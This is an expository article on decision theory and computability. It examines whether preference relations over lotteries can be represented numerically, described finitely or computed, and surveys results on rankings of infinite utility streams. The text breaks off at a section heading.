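# Preference relations over lotteries that cannot be computed or compactly described

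## Lotteries, preference relations and three meanings of "representable"

Decision theory describes an agent's tastes under risk with a preference relation, which records, for each pair of gambles, whether the first is at least as good as the second. The standard theory goes back to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that if the relation meets certain conditions, which modern textbooks list as four axioms, then there is a utility function that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

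Real people often violate the axioms, and a preference relation need not satisfy them. Without them, the relation can be any set of pairs of gambles. A counting argument shows that most such sets have no finite description. Some others can be described in a sentence, but no computer program can settle all the comparisons they contain. These facts belong partly to economics and partly to computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a program can solve in principle. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, argues for combining the two subjects and knew of no systematic discussion of computability in the philosophical literature on decision theory.

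### Outcomes and lotteries

A lottery gives each outcome a nonnegative probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the outcomes are a prize of $5 million (a, the best), a prize of $1 million (b) and nothing (c, the worst). *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), a version of expected-utility theory written for a proof-checking program, uses the example (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). With these prizes, that lottery pays $5 million with probability 20 per cent, $1 million with probability 50 per cent and nothing with probability 30 per cent. A sure outcome is also a lottery, so a can be written as (1, 0, 0).

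The three probabilities add up to one, so any two determine the third. The set of all lotteries is therefore two-dimensional and can be drawn as a triangle with a, b and c at the corners. On each edge, the outcome at the opposite corner has probability zero, and inside the triangle all three outcomes have positive probability. Mathematicians call this set the probability simplex. With two outcomes it is a line segment, and with four it is a solid tetrahedron.

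Two lotteries can be combined into a third. Suppose a weighted coin selects the lottery p = (0.7, 0.3, 0) with probability 0.6 and the lottery q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) otherwise. The overall chance of a is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.3 for b and 0.2 for c. Li calls the result, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the mix of p and q with weight 0.6. In the triangle, it lies six tenths of the way along the straight line from q to p.

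All the lotteries so far are rational lotteries, which have finitely many outcomes, each with a ratio of whole numbers as its probability, and so can be written down in full. The triangle also contains lotteries such as the one that yields a with probability 1/√2, a number whose decimal digits never end or settle into a repeating pattern, and c otherwise. Lotteries can also have infinitely many outcomes. Russell (2020) allows them in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, and economists routinely use bell-shaped distributions over sums of money, as Lopez-Wild points out. Infinite outcome sets bring difficulties of their own, but describing preferences is already a problem with two outcomes, because they give a continuum of lotteries.

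### Preference relations and the four axioms

In the broadest sense, a preference relation is a set of ordered pairs of lotteries. If the pair (p, q) is in the set, p is at least as good as q, written p ⪰ q. The agent strictly prefers p if p ⪰ q but not q ⪰ p. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written p ~ q, and if neither holds, the lotteries are incomparable. Many authors use the phrase more narrowly. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, niplav reserves it for relations that satisfy all four axioms, and Russell requires a "preference order" to be complete and transitive. The broad sense is the useful one for studying relations that violate the axioms.

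The axioms, for any lotteries p, q and r, are these.

- Completeness: p ⪰ q or q ⪰ p, or both.
- Transitivity: if p ⪰ q and q ⪰ r, then p ⪰ r.
- Continuity: if p ⪰ q ⪰ r, then some mix of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Independence: p ⪰ q holds if and only if, for every weight above zero, the mix of p with r is at least as good as the mix of q with r at the same weight.

Completeness excludes incomparable options, and critics object that it is too demanding for a finite mind or that some goods have no common measure. Transitivity excludes cycles, in which an agent strictly prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Such an agent might pay a little for each exchange and go round the cycle forever. An agent violates continuity if it prefers a to b but would refuse to exchange b for any gamble between a and c, however small the chance of c, because then no mix of a and c is exactly as good as b.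 Independence requires that a component shared by two lotteries not affect how they are ranked.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects these axioms to utility. For a finite set of outcomes, a relation satisfies all four exactly when there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

p ⪰ q if and only if Σ p(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)·u(x),

where each sum runs over the outcomes x. The zero and the unit of u are arbitrary: adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the ranking as it was.

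In the running example we can therefore set u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0. By continuity, b is exactly as good as a lottery that yields a with some probability β and c otherwise, so u(b) = β. If β = 0.6, the lottery (0.7, 0.3, 0) has expected utility 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, and the lottery (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has expected utility 0.38. A mix with weight 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second has expected utility 0.68, which equals 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.38. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the value of a mix is always the weighted average of the values of its parts.

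People in experiments do not always choose this way. In the Allais paradox, subjects prefer $1 million for certain (b) to the lottery (0.10, 0.89, 0.01), but they also prefer (0.10, 0, 0.90) to (0, 0.11, 0.89). An expected-utility maximiser makes the first choice only if β is greater than 10/11 and the second only if β is less than 10/11, so no utility function fits both. niplav traces the conflict to independence, because the second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a 0.89 chance of b replaced by a 0.89 chance of c in each lottery.

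### Algorithms and the questions they can settle

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine or a person can follow without using judgement. Long division is an example. Complexity theory studies what algorithms can do when time and memory are limited. Computability theory sets no limit on either, as long as the procedure ends after finitely many steps, so if a problem has no algorithm, a faster computer won't help.

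A family of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single algorithm always stops with the correct answer to any question in the family. "Is the number n prime?" is decidable, because one can try every smaller number above 1 as a divisor. For the agent with β = 0.6, "Is the rational lottery p at least as good as the rational lottery q?" is also decidable, because a program can answer it by multiplying and adding some fractions and comparing two totals.

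The notion applies only to infinite families of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Any finite list of questions also has a correct program, which stores the answers in a table. For example, the three sure outcomes form nine ordered pairs, so a table with nine entries can record any preference relation over them.

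For a semidecidable family, an algorithm stops and confirms every "yes", but may run forever when the answer is "no". For example, a program can look for a whole-number solution to a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients by trying all combinations in turn. It stops if it finds a solution. If there is none, it keeps searching, and the length of the wait never shows that no solution exists. If the "no" answers are also semidecidable, the family is decidable, because one can run both searches side by side until one of them stops.

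The standard example of an undecidable family is the halting problem, which is to determine, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop. It is semidecidable, because one can run the program and wait. Alan Turing's work of 1936 established that it is not decidable. Suppose that some program H always answered the question correctly. One could then write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when fed its own text, and does the opposite: D runs for ever if H predicts a stop, and stops if H predicts an endless run. When D is fed its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts for D. H is therefore wrong about D, so no program can answer the question correctly in every case.

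Real numbers raise a related difficulty, because most of them have infinitely many digits and no program can print them all. A real number is computable if some program, given any positive margin of error, outputs a fraction within that margin of the number. Every fraction is computable, and so are √2 and π. An example of an uncomputable number is the binary fraction whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program in a numbered list of all programs halts, and 0 if it does not. This number is well defined, but a program that could approximate it to within any given error could be used to find each digit, and so to solve the halting problem.

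### Three questions in one word

Economists say that a utility function represents a preference relation. A computer scientist might represent the same relation by a formula or a program, which is a different sense of "represent".

In one sense, a preference relation is representable if it has a numerical representation, a function V that gives every lottery a real number such that p ⪰ q exactly when V(p) ≥ V(q). V must exist, but nobody has to be able to write it down. Because ≥ is complete and transitive on the real numbers, only a complete and transitive preference relation can have such a function. Expected utility is the special case in which V is linear in the probabilities. An agent who cared only about predictability and ranked lotteries by the probability of their most likely outcome would have a numerical representation but no expected-utility one. All three sure outcomes would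 tie at 1, while an even chance of a and b would score 1/2, which violates independence.

Another question is whether the relation has a finite description, meaning a finite text in ordinary mathematical language that singles it out from all others. The text may refer to anything well defined, including whether programs halt. It need not help anyone work out a given comparison.

A further question is whether an algorithm can take any two lotteries and output whether the first is at least as good as the second. The algorithm's input must be finite, so the simplest version of the question concerns rational lotteries. Lopez-Wild follows the usual definition, in which the members of a countable set are numbered and a relation on the set is computable if a program can decide, from any two of the numbers, whether the corresponding members stand in the relation. The full triangle has uncountably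 many points, so they cannot all be numbered, and comparing arbitrary lotteries requires a definition based on approximation.

An algorithm for comparing rational lotteries is also a finite description of how the agent ranks them, since its program is a finite text, but a description need not yield an algorithm. A numerical representation neither requires the other two nor follows from them. Consider an agent who strictly prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and who can compare no other pair of distinct lotteries. That sentence describes the relation, and a very short program decides it for rational lotteries, but no function V represents it. A numerical representation can also exist without being computable. If the "outcomes" are entire histories of the universe, as some defenders of the theory intend, nothing guarantees that the utility function is computable, as niplav (2023) remarks in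 some shorter notes.

Lopez-Wild quotes the philosopher James M. Joyce, who regards expected utility as a standard that makes choices right, not a guide to deliberation. On Joyce's account, the agent need not calculate anything, provided that a third party who knew the agent's ranking could represent it by utilities. It then seems enough to prove that a utility function exists, and one may doubt that computability matters to the theory of rational choice at all. Lopez-Wild replies that a third party who wants to predict the agent's choices, such as an economist, must actually have a utility function. For infinite outcome sets, the classical theorem guarantees that one exists but does not, in general, give a method for finding it. This argument is convincing where the aim is prediction. It has less force against someone who treats the axioms purely as norms, and who can accept that an agent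 might be rational in a way that nobody can check.

### The claim about arbitrary relations

niplav's essay is about repairing preferences: the aim is to find procedures that turn a relation that violates the axioms into one that satisfies them. For sure outcomes the raw material is easy to store, as a diagram with an arrow for each preference. For lotteries niplav first tries to keep the diagram and attach a number to each arrow for the strength of the preference. This fails on simple cases. Let an agent prefer (0.75, 0.25, 0) to (0.25, 0.75, 0), which suggests that a is better than b, and also prefer (0.3, 0.7, 0) to (0.7, 0.3, 0), which suggests the reverse. One number on the arrow between a and b cannot record both.

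The alternative is to allow any relation over the lotteries. Such relations can express every possible inconsistency, because a relation is just a set of pairs. But niplav holds that such a relation can be "uncountably large and without compact representation", and so impossible to handle computationally. "Uncountably large" means that even an infinite numbered list could not contain all its pairs. niplav mistakenly writes that this begins with a single outcome; it takes at least two, because one outcome allows only one lottery. niplav supports the overall claim with an example, a relation in which preference depends on whether a probability is a computable number, but gives no proof. niplav also reports finding no method for making arbitrary relations consistent, and leaves open whether some other structure could encode all inconsistent preferences and remain tractable.

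The claim goes from a relation's size to whether it can be described, and from there to whether it can be computed, but neither step follows automatically. The expected-utility relation with β = 0.6 also contains uncountably many pairs, yet that one fraction determines all of them, so an uncountable relation can still have a finite description. niplav's example can be defined in one sentence, so the lack of a finite description cannot be why no program can compute it.

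## How many relations there are, and why most cannot be described

A description has to single out one relation from all the alternatives, so the length it needs depends on how many there are. A text of b binary digits, or bits, can distinguish at most 2^b of them. The number of pairs inside the relation matters much less, as the expected-utility ranking with β = 0.6 shows. Arbitrary relations are hard to describe because there are so many of them to tell apart, so niplav's phrase "uncountably large" describes the wrong quantity, the size of each relation.

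### Relations over sure outcomes

Five sure outcomes form 25 ordered pairs, including each outcome paired with itself. A relation may contain or omit each pair independently, so there are 2^25, or 33,554,432, relations. In general, n outcomes allow 2^(n²) relations. There are far fewer strict rankings, which list the outcomes from best to worst without ties. Any of the five outcomes can come first, any of the other four second, and so on, so there are 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 strict rankings.

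| Outcomes | All relations | Rankings, ties allowed | Strict rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 512 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 75 | 24 |
| 5 | 33,554,432 | 541 | 120 |
| 6 | 68,719,476,736 | 4,683 | 720 |

Seven bits are enough to pick out one of the 120 strict rankings, while an arbitrary relation on five outcomes takes 25.

niplav went through the whole five-outcome list by computer, looking for the strict rankings that differ from each relation in the fewest pairs. These are the natural candidates for a repaired version of it. Fewer than 10 per cent of the relations had a single closest ranking, and on average 9.43 rankings tied for closest. For six outcomes niplav used a sample of 90,927 relations, because the full list has almost 69 billion.

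### Lotteries in whole percentages

The numbers grow much faster with lotteries. If there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and every probability is a whole percentage, a lottery divides 100 percentage points among the outcomes. Each lottery can be drawn as a row of 100 points and two dividers, where the points before the first divider go to a, those between the dividers go to b, and the rest go to c. The row has 102 places, and there are 102 × 101 / 2 = 5,151 ways to choose two of them for the dividers, so there are 5,151 lotteries. The same method gives C(k+n−1, n−1) lotteries for n outcomes and probabilities in steps of 1/k, where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from r.

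The 5,151 lotteries form 5,151² = 26,532,801 ordered pairs. A table with one bit for each pair would take about 3.3 megabytes, which a computer can easily store. But the table grows quickly with finer probabilities or more outcomes. If probabilities come in steps of a tenth of a per cent, there are 501,501 lotteries and about 250 billion pairs, which would take 31 gigabytes. With ten outcomes and whole percentages, there are more than four trillion lotteries and about 1.8 × 10^25 pairs.

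Each of these relations has a finite description, namely its table. The practical question is whether it also has a shorter one, as an expected-utility ranking does.

### Most tables have no shorter description

Suppose that a table has m bits, so that there are 2^m possible relations. Choose any language in which each text, written in bits, describes at most one relation. It could be a programming language, where a text describes whatever table it prints when a computer runs it. To shorten a table by c bits or more, one needs a text of at most m − c bits. The number of such texts, including the empty one, is

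1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−c) = 2^(m−c+1) − 1.

Dividing by 2^m, the number of relations, shows that fewer than one relation in 2^(c−1) has a text at least c bits shorter than its table. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by 21 bits. For the 5,151 lotteries, removing 265,000 bits would shorten the table by only about one per cent, and fewer than one relation in 2^264,999 can be shortened that much.

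A different language can change which relations have short descriptions, but the limit remains because the number of short texts is the same. Treating relations as the same when they differ only in the names of the outcomes also helps little. There are only 100! ways to rename 100 outcomes, so this saves at most 525 bits out of 10,000.

The length of the shortest program that prints an object is its Kolmogorov complexity. *Kolmogorov Random Graphs and the Incompressibility Method* applies this idea to graphs, which are networks of points where each pair of points is either joined by a line or not. Almost all graphs have high complexity, which alone reveals much about their structure, because any strong regularity would permit a shorter description. The same reasoning applies to preference relations. A large relation that contained 60 per cent of all possible pairs could be compressed, so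 an incompressible one must contain about half of them, as if a coin toss had decided whether to include each pair. Among pairs of different lotteries, about half show a strict preference, a quarter are ties and a quarter are incomparable. Changing a lottery by one percentage point may change which of these applies.

There is no reason to think that people or machines have preferences like this. If a mechanism smaller than the table produces an agent's comparisons, describing the mechanism gives a shorter description of the relation. The argument is about formats for storing preferences. niplav wanted a tractable structure that could encode every inconsistent preference. On a grid of lotteries, a format that covers every relation can be much shorter than the table for only a tiny fraction of them. A compact format has to exclude most relations, but it may still include the inconsistencies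 people show, such as the Allais pattern.

### All lotteries

If the probabilities can be any real numbers, we can no longer use a table. A single outcome still allows only the two relations in the first row of the table above. With two outcomes, the probability of the better outcome determines the lottery, so there are as many lotteries as real numbers between 0 and 1.

Mathematicians write ℵ₀ (aleph-null) for the size of a countably infinite set, such as the whole numbers. There are 2^ℵ₀ real numbers, which is a larger infinity. There are also 2^ℵ₀ ordered pairs of lotteries, because alternating the digits of two real numbers merges them into one. A relation can contain or omit each pair, so there are 2^(2^ℵ₀) relations, which is larger still. The count is the same for any finite number of outcomes greater than one.

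Finite texts are countable because they can be listed by length, and alphabetically within each length. Each text describes at most one relation, so nearly all relations over lotteries have no description. This is true even for rational lotteries alone. Rational lotteries and their pairs are countable, but there are still 2^ℵ₀ relations over them, which is more than the number of texts.

For rational lotteries, we can even give a recipe for a relation that has no description. We number the pairs of lotteries, and we number the relations that have a description as R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on. We then define D as the relation that contains the nth pair exactly when Rₙ does not. D differs from every Rₙ on the nth pair, so it has no description, but this recipe seems to be a description of D.

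The puzzle disappears once we fix the language. The recipe uses the phrase "the relation that the nth text describes", which a language rich enough for ordinary mathematics cannot define for its own texts. D can therefore be described in a richer language but not in the original one. *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory* (2011) examines the corresponding claim that some real numbers must be indefinable because there are only countably many definitions. This argument is valid for any fixed mathematical structure whose language has countably many symbols. It cannot be carried out within set theory when "definable" means definable in the whole universe of sets, because set theory cannot express that notion. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, it even has models in which every object has a definition.

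In such a model, every preference relation has a definition too. *Can each number be specified by a finite text?* (2019) describes a model of this kind and quotes the logician John Myhill, who in 1952 called the argument for "nameless sets" fallacious. Seen from outside, the model contains only countably many real numbers. The list that enumerates them is not in the model, so inside the model they are still uncountable, as Cantor's theorem requires.

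The safest claim is that, for any given language whose meaning set theory can define, most relations have no description in that language. This includes programming languages, because set theory can define exactly what a program does. Programs can decide only countably many of the 2^ℵ₀ relations over rational lotteries, which is a theorem and so holds in every model of set theory.

### Completing a ranking that has gaps

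The counting argument does not show that any relation of interest is hard to describe. More natural examples come from trying to complete an incomplete ranking. In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that any partial order can be extended to a complete one. Applied to preferences, the result is that if a transitive ranking leaves some options incomparable, there is a complete and transitive ranking that keeps all its strict preferences.

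Consider an agent who prefers one lottery to another only if it has a higher chance of the best outcome a or a higher chance of getting at least b, and is no lower on the other count. This agent prefers (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), but cannot compare (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), which offers a higher chance of a and a lower chance of at least b. Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that some complete ranking agrees with all the agent's preferences. Here expected utility with any β strictly between 0 and 1 is such a ranking, so the theorem is not needed. In the incomparable pair, the first lottery ranks higher with β = 0.6 (0.50 to 0.42) and lower with β = 0.2 (0.30 to 0.34).

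One can complete a partial order on a finite set of options by ranking one of two incomparable options above the other, adding everything that follows by transitivity, and repeating until no gaps remain. For rational lotteries, one can number the pairs and go through them in order, so a definable partial order has a definable completion. If the options are uncountable, the pairs cannot be numbered, and the general proof uses the axiom of choice. Under this axiom, every collection of nonempty sets has a function that picks one member from each set, even if nobody can state a rule for picking. The proof therefore shows that a completion exists without identifying one.

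### Impartial rankings of infinite streams

The most thoroughly studied case where this matters comes from welfare economics. An infinite utility stream is a sequence (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) in which xₙ is the well-being of the nth generation. Many philosophers and economists in the utilitarian tradition, including Henry Sidgwick and Frank Ramsey, held that a generation's place in time should not affect how much its well-being counts. The impartiality condition formalizes this by requiring that a stream remain exactly as good when two generations swap their levels of well-being. The weak Pareto condition adds that one stream is better than another if every generation is better off in it.

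Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there are complete and transitive rankings that satisfy both conditions. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued utility function can represent such a ranking. Svensson began with a partial ranking, in which one stream is better than another if, after some reordering of finitely many generations, it is at least as good for every generation and better for at least one. He then used an extension theorem of Szpilrajn's type to rank the remaining pairs.

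The main result of Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007) is that such a ranking cannot be measurable, which explains why nobody had written one down. If it were measurable, there would be a definite probability that one randomly drawn stream is at least as good as another, where each generation's well-being in both streams is chosen independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

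Suppose such a ranking existed. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, any event that is unaffected by reordering finitely many random draws has probability 0 or 1. Because the ranking is impartial, "the first stream is strictly better" is such an event. By symmetry, "the second stream is strictly better" has the same probability. The two events cannot both occur, so each has probability 0, and two random streams tie with probability 1. Some stream x* therefore ties with almost all others.

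We give each generation a ceiling slightly below 1, with the ceilings approaching 1 so fast that a random stream stays below all of them with probability greater than one half. In each stream that does, we raise every generation's value by half the gap between its ceiling and 1. The raised streams also have a total probability greater than one half. By the Pareto condition, each raised stream is strictly better than its original. Almost all the originals tie with x*, so almost all the raised streams are strictly better than x*. This contradicts the fact that x* ties with almost every stream.

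Zame concluded that the existence of a complete, impartial and Paretian ranking cannot be proved if a weaker principle, dependent choice, replaces the full axiom of choice in the standard axioms of set theory. Dependent choice allows an infinite sequence of choices made one after another, which is enough for almost all of formal economics and classical analysis. Zame's conclusion relies on a model of set theory that Robert Solovay constructed in 1970. The model satisfies these weaker axioms, every set of real numbers in it is measurable, and it contains no such ranking.

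The other conclusion is that, even with the full axiom of choice, no explicitly defined relation can be proved to satisfy all the conditions. "Explicitly defined" is meant broadly, since the definition may be any formula of set theory and mention a real number and any sequence of ordinals, the numbers that extend counting into the infinite.

This limits what can be proved, but some definition may still pick out such a ranking. In a model where every object has a definition, Svensson's theorem still holds, so the ranking exists and has a definition, though ZFC cannot prove that the definition works.

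Zame also claimed that almost all pairs of streams must tie under any such ranking. Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*. They complete Svensson's partial ranking without adding ties, and two random streams then tie with probability zero. Zame's proof combined two sets in a way that is valid only if both are measurable. The argument against measurability still holds because it assumes measurability for the sake of contradiction, so the conclusions about proof and definition also hold.

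A different approach gives a similar result for streams of zeros and ones. In *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (2009, published in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* in 2010), Lauwers used a Pareto condition of intermediate strength, under which a stream is better if infinitely many generations gain and none loses. He proved that if a complete, transitive and impartial ranking satisfies this condition, then a non-Ramsey set exists. A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Such collections do not exist in Solovay's model either.

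The construction turns the ranking into such a collection. An infinite set S, say {1, 4, 6, 9, …}, divides the generations into blocks: 1 to 3, 4 to 5, 6 to 8 and so on. One stream gives well-being 1 to the generations in the odd-numbered blocks and 0 to the rest, and the other does the reverse. S belongs to the collection if the stream that gives 1 to the even-numbered blocks is strictly better. Removing the number 1 from such an S removes the first block, so the odd-numbered blocks become even-numbered and vice versa. The stream that was better for S now gives 1 to the odd-numbered blocks. The other stream is the same as before except that it gives 0 to the generations in the removed block, so it is still worse and the smaller set is outside the collection. If S is outside the collection, impartiality and the Pareto condition make it possible to find a subset of S that belongs to the collection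 by removing other numbers.

The two results depend on the exact assumptions. When well-being can take any value from 0 to 1, Zame needs only the weak Pareto condition, so that result is the stronger one. When well-being can only be 0 or 1, Zame assumes that a gain for even a single generation makes a stream better, and Lauwers assumes less. Some condition of this sort is necessary, because Zame points out that the weak Pareto condition alone allows an explicit ranking of these streams in which the stream of all ones is best and all the others tie.

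Solovay's model also relies on an assumption beyond the standard axioms, that the existence of an inaccessible cardinal (a very large infinite number) is consistent. Dubey and Laguzzi (2019), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, connected these rankings to a different kind of irregular set, those without the property of Baire. Greinecker and Nielsen note that dependent choice is consistent with the absence of such sets, without any assumption about inaccessible cardinals. Showing that these rankings exist therefore requires more than dependent choice, whether or not one accepts Solovay's assumption.

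A stream differs from a lottery because its entries are not probabilities and every generation receives its share, whereas a lottery delivers only one of its outcomes. The results still apply to preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are streams, because a complete relation over lotteries also ranks the sure outcomes. They don't rule out complete rankings that can be written down for lotteries over finitely many outcomes, since expected utility gives such rankings.

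Some infinite lotteries raise a similar difficulty. Lauwers (2017), in *Infinite Lotteries, large and small sets*, considered ways to assign a probability to every set of whole numbers. Proving that an assignment meeting certain weak conditions exists requires something like the axiom of choice. A lottery that yields the number n with probability 1/2^n needs no such axiom, so it must not meet those conditions.

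### Keeping the gaps

An agent can leave its ranking incomplete. In the survey *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Lauwers (2014) argues that Svensson's existence proof is almost no help in deciding how to rank streams, and recommends starting from a partial ordering that people can define and discuss. One example is Svensson's partial ranking, the Suppes–Sen principle. Every transitive ranking that is impartial and counts any single generation's gain as an improvement agrees with it.

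Lauwers uses three streams of well-being to illustrate how much the Suppes–Sen principle leaves open. All three eventually settle at 0.5 for ever. Before that, x gives 0.3 to 3,001 generations, y gives 0.2 to 2,000, and z gives 0.1 to 1,000 and then 0.3 to the next 1,000. The principle cannot compare any two of them. If we add up well-being over the first 3,001 generations, y and z tie at 900.5 and x comes last with 900.3. If we give priority to the worst-off generation, x is best and z is worst. Both rules have explicit definitions, but they fill the same gaps differently. Lauwers thinks the Suppes–Sen principle is incomplete because it takes no side between them.

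Another explicit rule, the overtaking criterion, ranks one stream above another if its running total eventually stays ahead by some fixed margin. It prefers (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, …) to (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, …) because the first total is always ahead by at least 0.1. But it cannot compare a stream that repeats 1, 0, 0, 1 forever with one that repeats 0, 1, 1, 0, because the two totals keep overtaking each other.

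Giving up one of the other conditions makes a complete and explicit ranking possible. Discounting, which gives each later generation a smaller weight, violates impartiality, and the effect can be large. Lauwers reproduces figures showing that a dollar invested today for a payoff in 200 years must return $16.13 to be worthwhile at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, and $206.11 at 2.7 per cent. Judging a stream by its infimum, the highest level that no generation falls below, preserves impartiality but violates the Pareto condition. The stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) then ties with a stream of zeros, although every generation in it is better off.

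Lauwers's proposal is attractive for saying which streams are better, since a ranking that nobody can specify gives no guidance. It is less satisfactory for an agent that must choose between two options it cannot rank. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that orthodox decision theory has no advice for such an agent, because it treats incomplete preferences as irrational. They argue that the theory should change because incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life.

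## How much each axiom shortens the description

An axiom shortens the description of a preference relation by ruling out other relations. On the grid of 5,151 whole-percentage lotteries over a, b and c, an arbitrary relation takes 26.5 million bits. A complete and transitive relation is a ranking that allows ties, which takes about 59,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. With all four axioms, 16 bits are enough, because only 36,529 rankings are possible. If a is best and c worst, the ranking depends only on where β lies among the fractions with denominators up to 100, and the total covers all orders of the three outcomes.

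These figures grow as the grid becomes finer. For the full set of lotteries, it is more useful to identify the numbers that determine the relation and count them for n outcomes.

### All four axioms

The proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the numbers. Suppose that the agent ranks a at the top and c at the bottom of the three sure outcomes, and strictly prefers a to c. (If a and c tie, then all lotteries tie and there is nothing more to describe.)

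Among gambles between a and c, a higher chance of a is better. For example, independence implies that a 70 per cent chance of a is better than a 50 per cent chance. Getting a for certain is better than the 50 per cent chance because, by independence, replacing a with c in half of a lottery makes it worse. The 70 per cent chance is a mix of a for certain, with weight 0.4, and the 50 per cent chance, with weight 0.6. By independence again, this mix is better than the 50 per cent chance.

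Continuity then guarantees that some gamble between a and c, with chance β of a, is exactly as good as b. There is only one such gamble, because a higher chance of a would make it better than b and a lower chance would make it worse.

Independence also allows us to replace b, inside any lottery, with the equally good gamble that gives a with probability β and c otherwise. If β = 0.6, the lottery (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) over a, b and c is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 chance of a and c otherwise. We can therefore compare any two lotteries by their chances of a after this replacement, so β determines every comparison.

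With n outcomes, each of the n − 2 outcomes between the best and the worst needs its own calibration. Once we know which outcomes are best and worst, an agent with ten outcomes has eight free numbers. We can find β by asking the agent to choose between b and lotteries over a and c. An agent with β = 0.6 prefers b to an even chance of a and c, but prefers a 75 per cent chance of a, with c otherwise, to b. These two answers show that β lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further question can halve the interval, so ten questions locate β to within a thousandth.

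### Without continuity

If an agent's preference relation satisfies every axiom except continuity, a list of at most n − 1 utility functions, in order of priority, represents it (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989, *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*). The agent compares two lotteries by the first function and uses each later function only to break ties left by the earlier ones. This ordering is called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words in the same way. Melvin Hausner developed the theory in 1954.

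Suppose an agent regards c as ruin. It minimises the chance of c and, among lotteries with the same chance of c, maximises the chance of a. Its first utility function gives 1 to a and b and 0 to c, and its second gives 1 to a and 0 to b and c. It prefers (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), because the chances of ruin are equal and the first has the higher chance of a. It prefers b for certain to any gamble between a and c, even one that yields a with probability 0.999999. Blume and colleagues credit the economist John Chipman with a similar model of bankruptcy, in which the second function is expected wealth.

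Less extreme agents also violate continuity. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, considers one that maximises expected money and breaks ties in favour of the lower variance. With our prizes, a 20 per cent chance of $5 million has the same expected value as $1 million for certain, so this agent prefers the certain million, but it would prefer any higher chance of the $5 million. No gamble between a and c is therefore exactly as good as b. Variance is not linear in the probabilities, but the expected square of the payoff is, and the two give the same ranking among lotteries with the same mean.

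We can see why n − 1 functions are enough by drawing an arrow in the triangle from a lottery q to a lottery p. Under independence, the comparison depends only on the arrow's direction. The arrows that are improvements lie on one side of some straight line, and the first utility function increases toward that side. It is constant along the line, so a second function has to rank the lotteries there, and together the two functions determine every comparison. With more outcomes, the arrows fill a space of n − 1 dimensions, and each function removes at least one dimension from the undecided part.

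For three outcomes, the description therefore consists of one number, the slope of the line, and a choice between two directions along it. For n outcomes, it takes at most (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 numbers and one such choice, so ten outcomes take at most 36 numbers and the choice.

If the utilities are fractions, a program can decide every comparison of rational lotteries by computing the first pair of totals and moving on to the next pair when they are equal. Yet no real-valued function V represents the ruin-averse agent's ranking of all lotteries. For each number t between 0 and 1, take two lotteries, one that yields a with probability t and one that yields b with probability t, where both yield c otherwise. The first is strictly better, so V would leave a gap between their values. Gaps for different values of t could not overlap, because the agent always prefers a lower chance of ruin. Each gap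 would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of t and only countably many fractions.

The argument is a special case of Gerard Debreu's general condition. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) states that a ranking of an uncountable set has a numerical representation only if some countable subset separates its members. A ranking of a countable set always has a numerical representation, so the ruin-averse agent's ranking of rational lotteries does too. We can number the rational lotteries and let V(p) be the sum of 1/2^i over all i for which the ith lottery is worse than p. V is not an expected utility, and no expected utility represents the agent's ranking, even on rational lotteries alone. Any utility function that put a above b and b above c would favour a gamble between a and c over b if the chance of a were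 close enough to 1.

Blume and colleagues report the view that continuity is more a mathematical convenience than a fact about behaviour. Finite data cannot show whether an agent's preferences are continuous. On the whole-percentage grid, for example, an expected-utility maximiser with β = 0.995 makes the same choices as the ruin-averse agent, because no lottery on the grid has a chance of ruin between 0 and 1 per cent. For any other finite set of lotteries, some value of β also makes the two agents choose identically.

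### Without completeness

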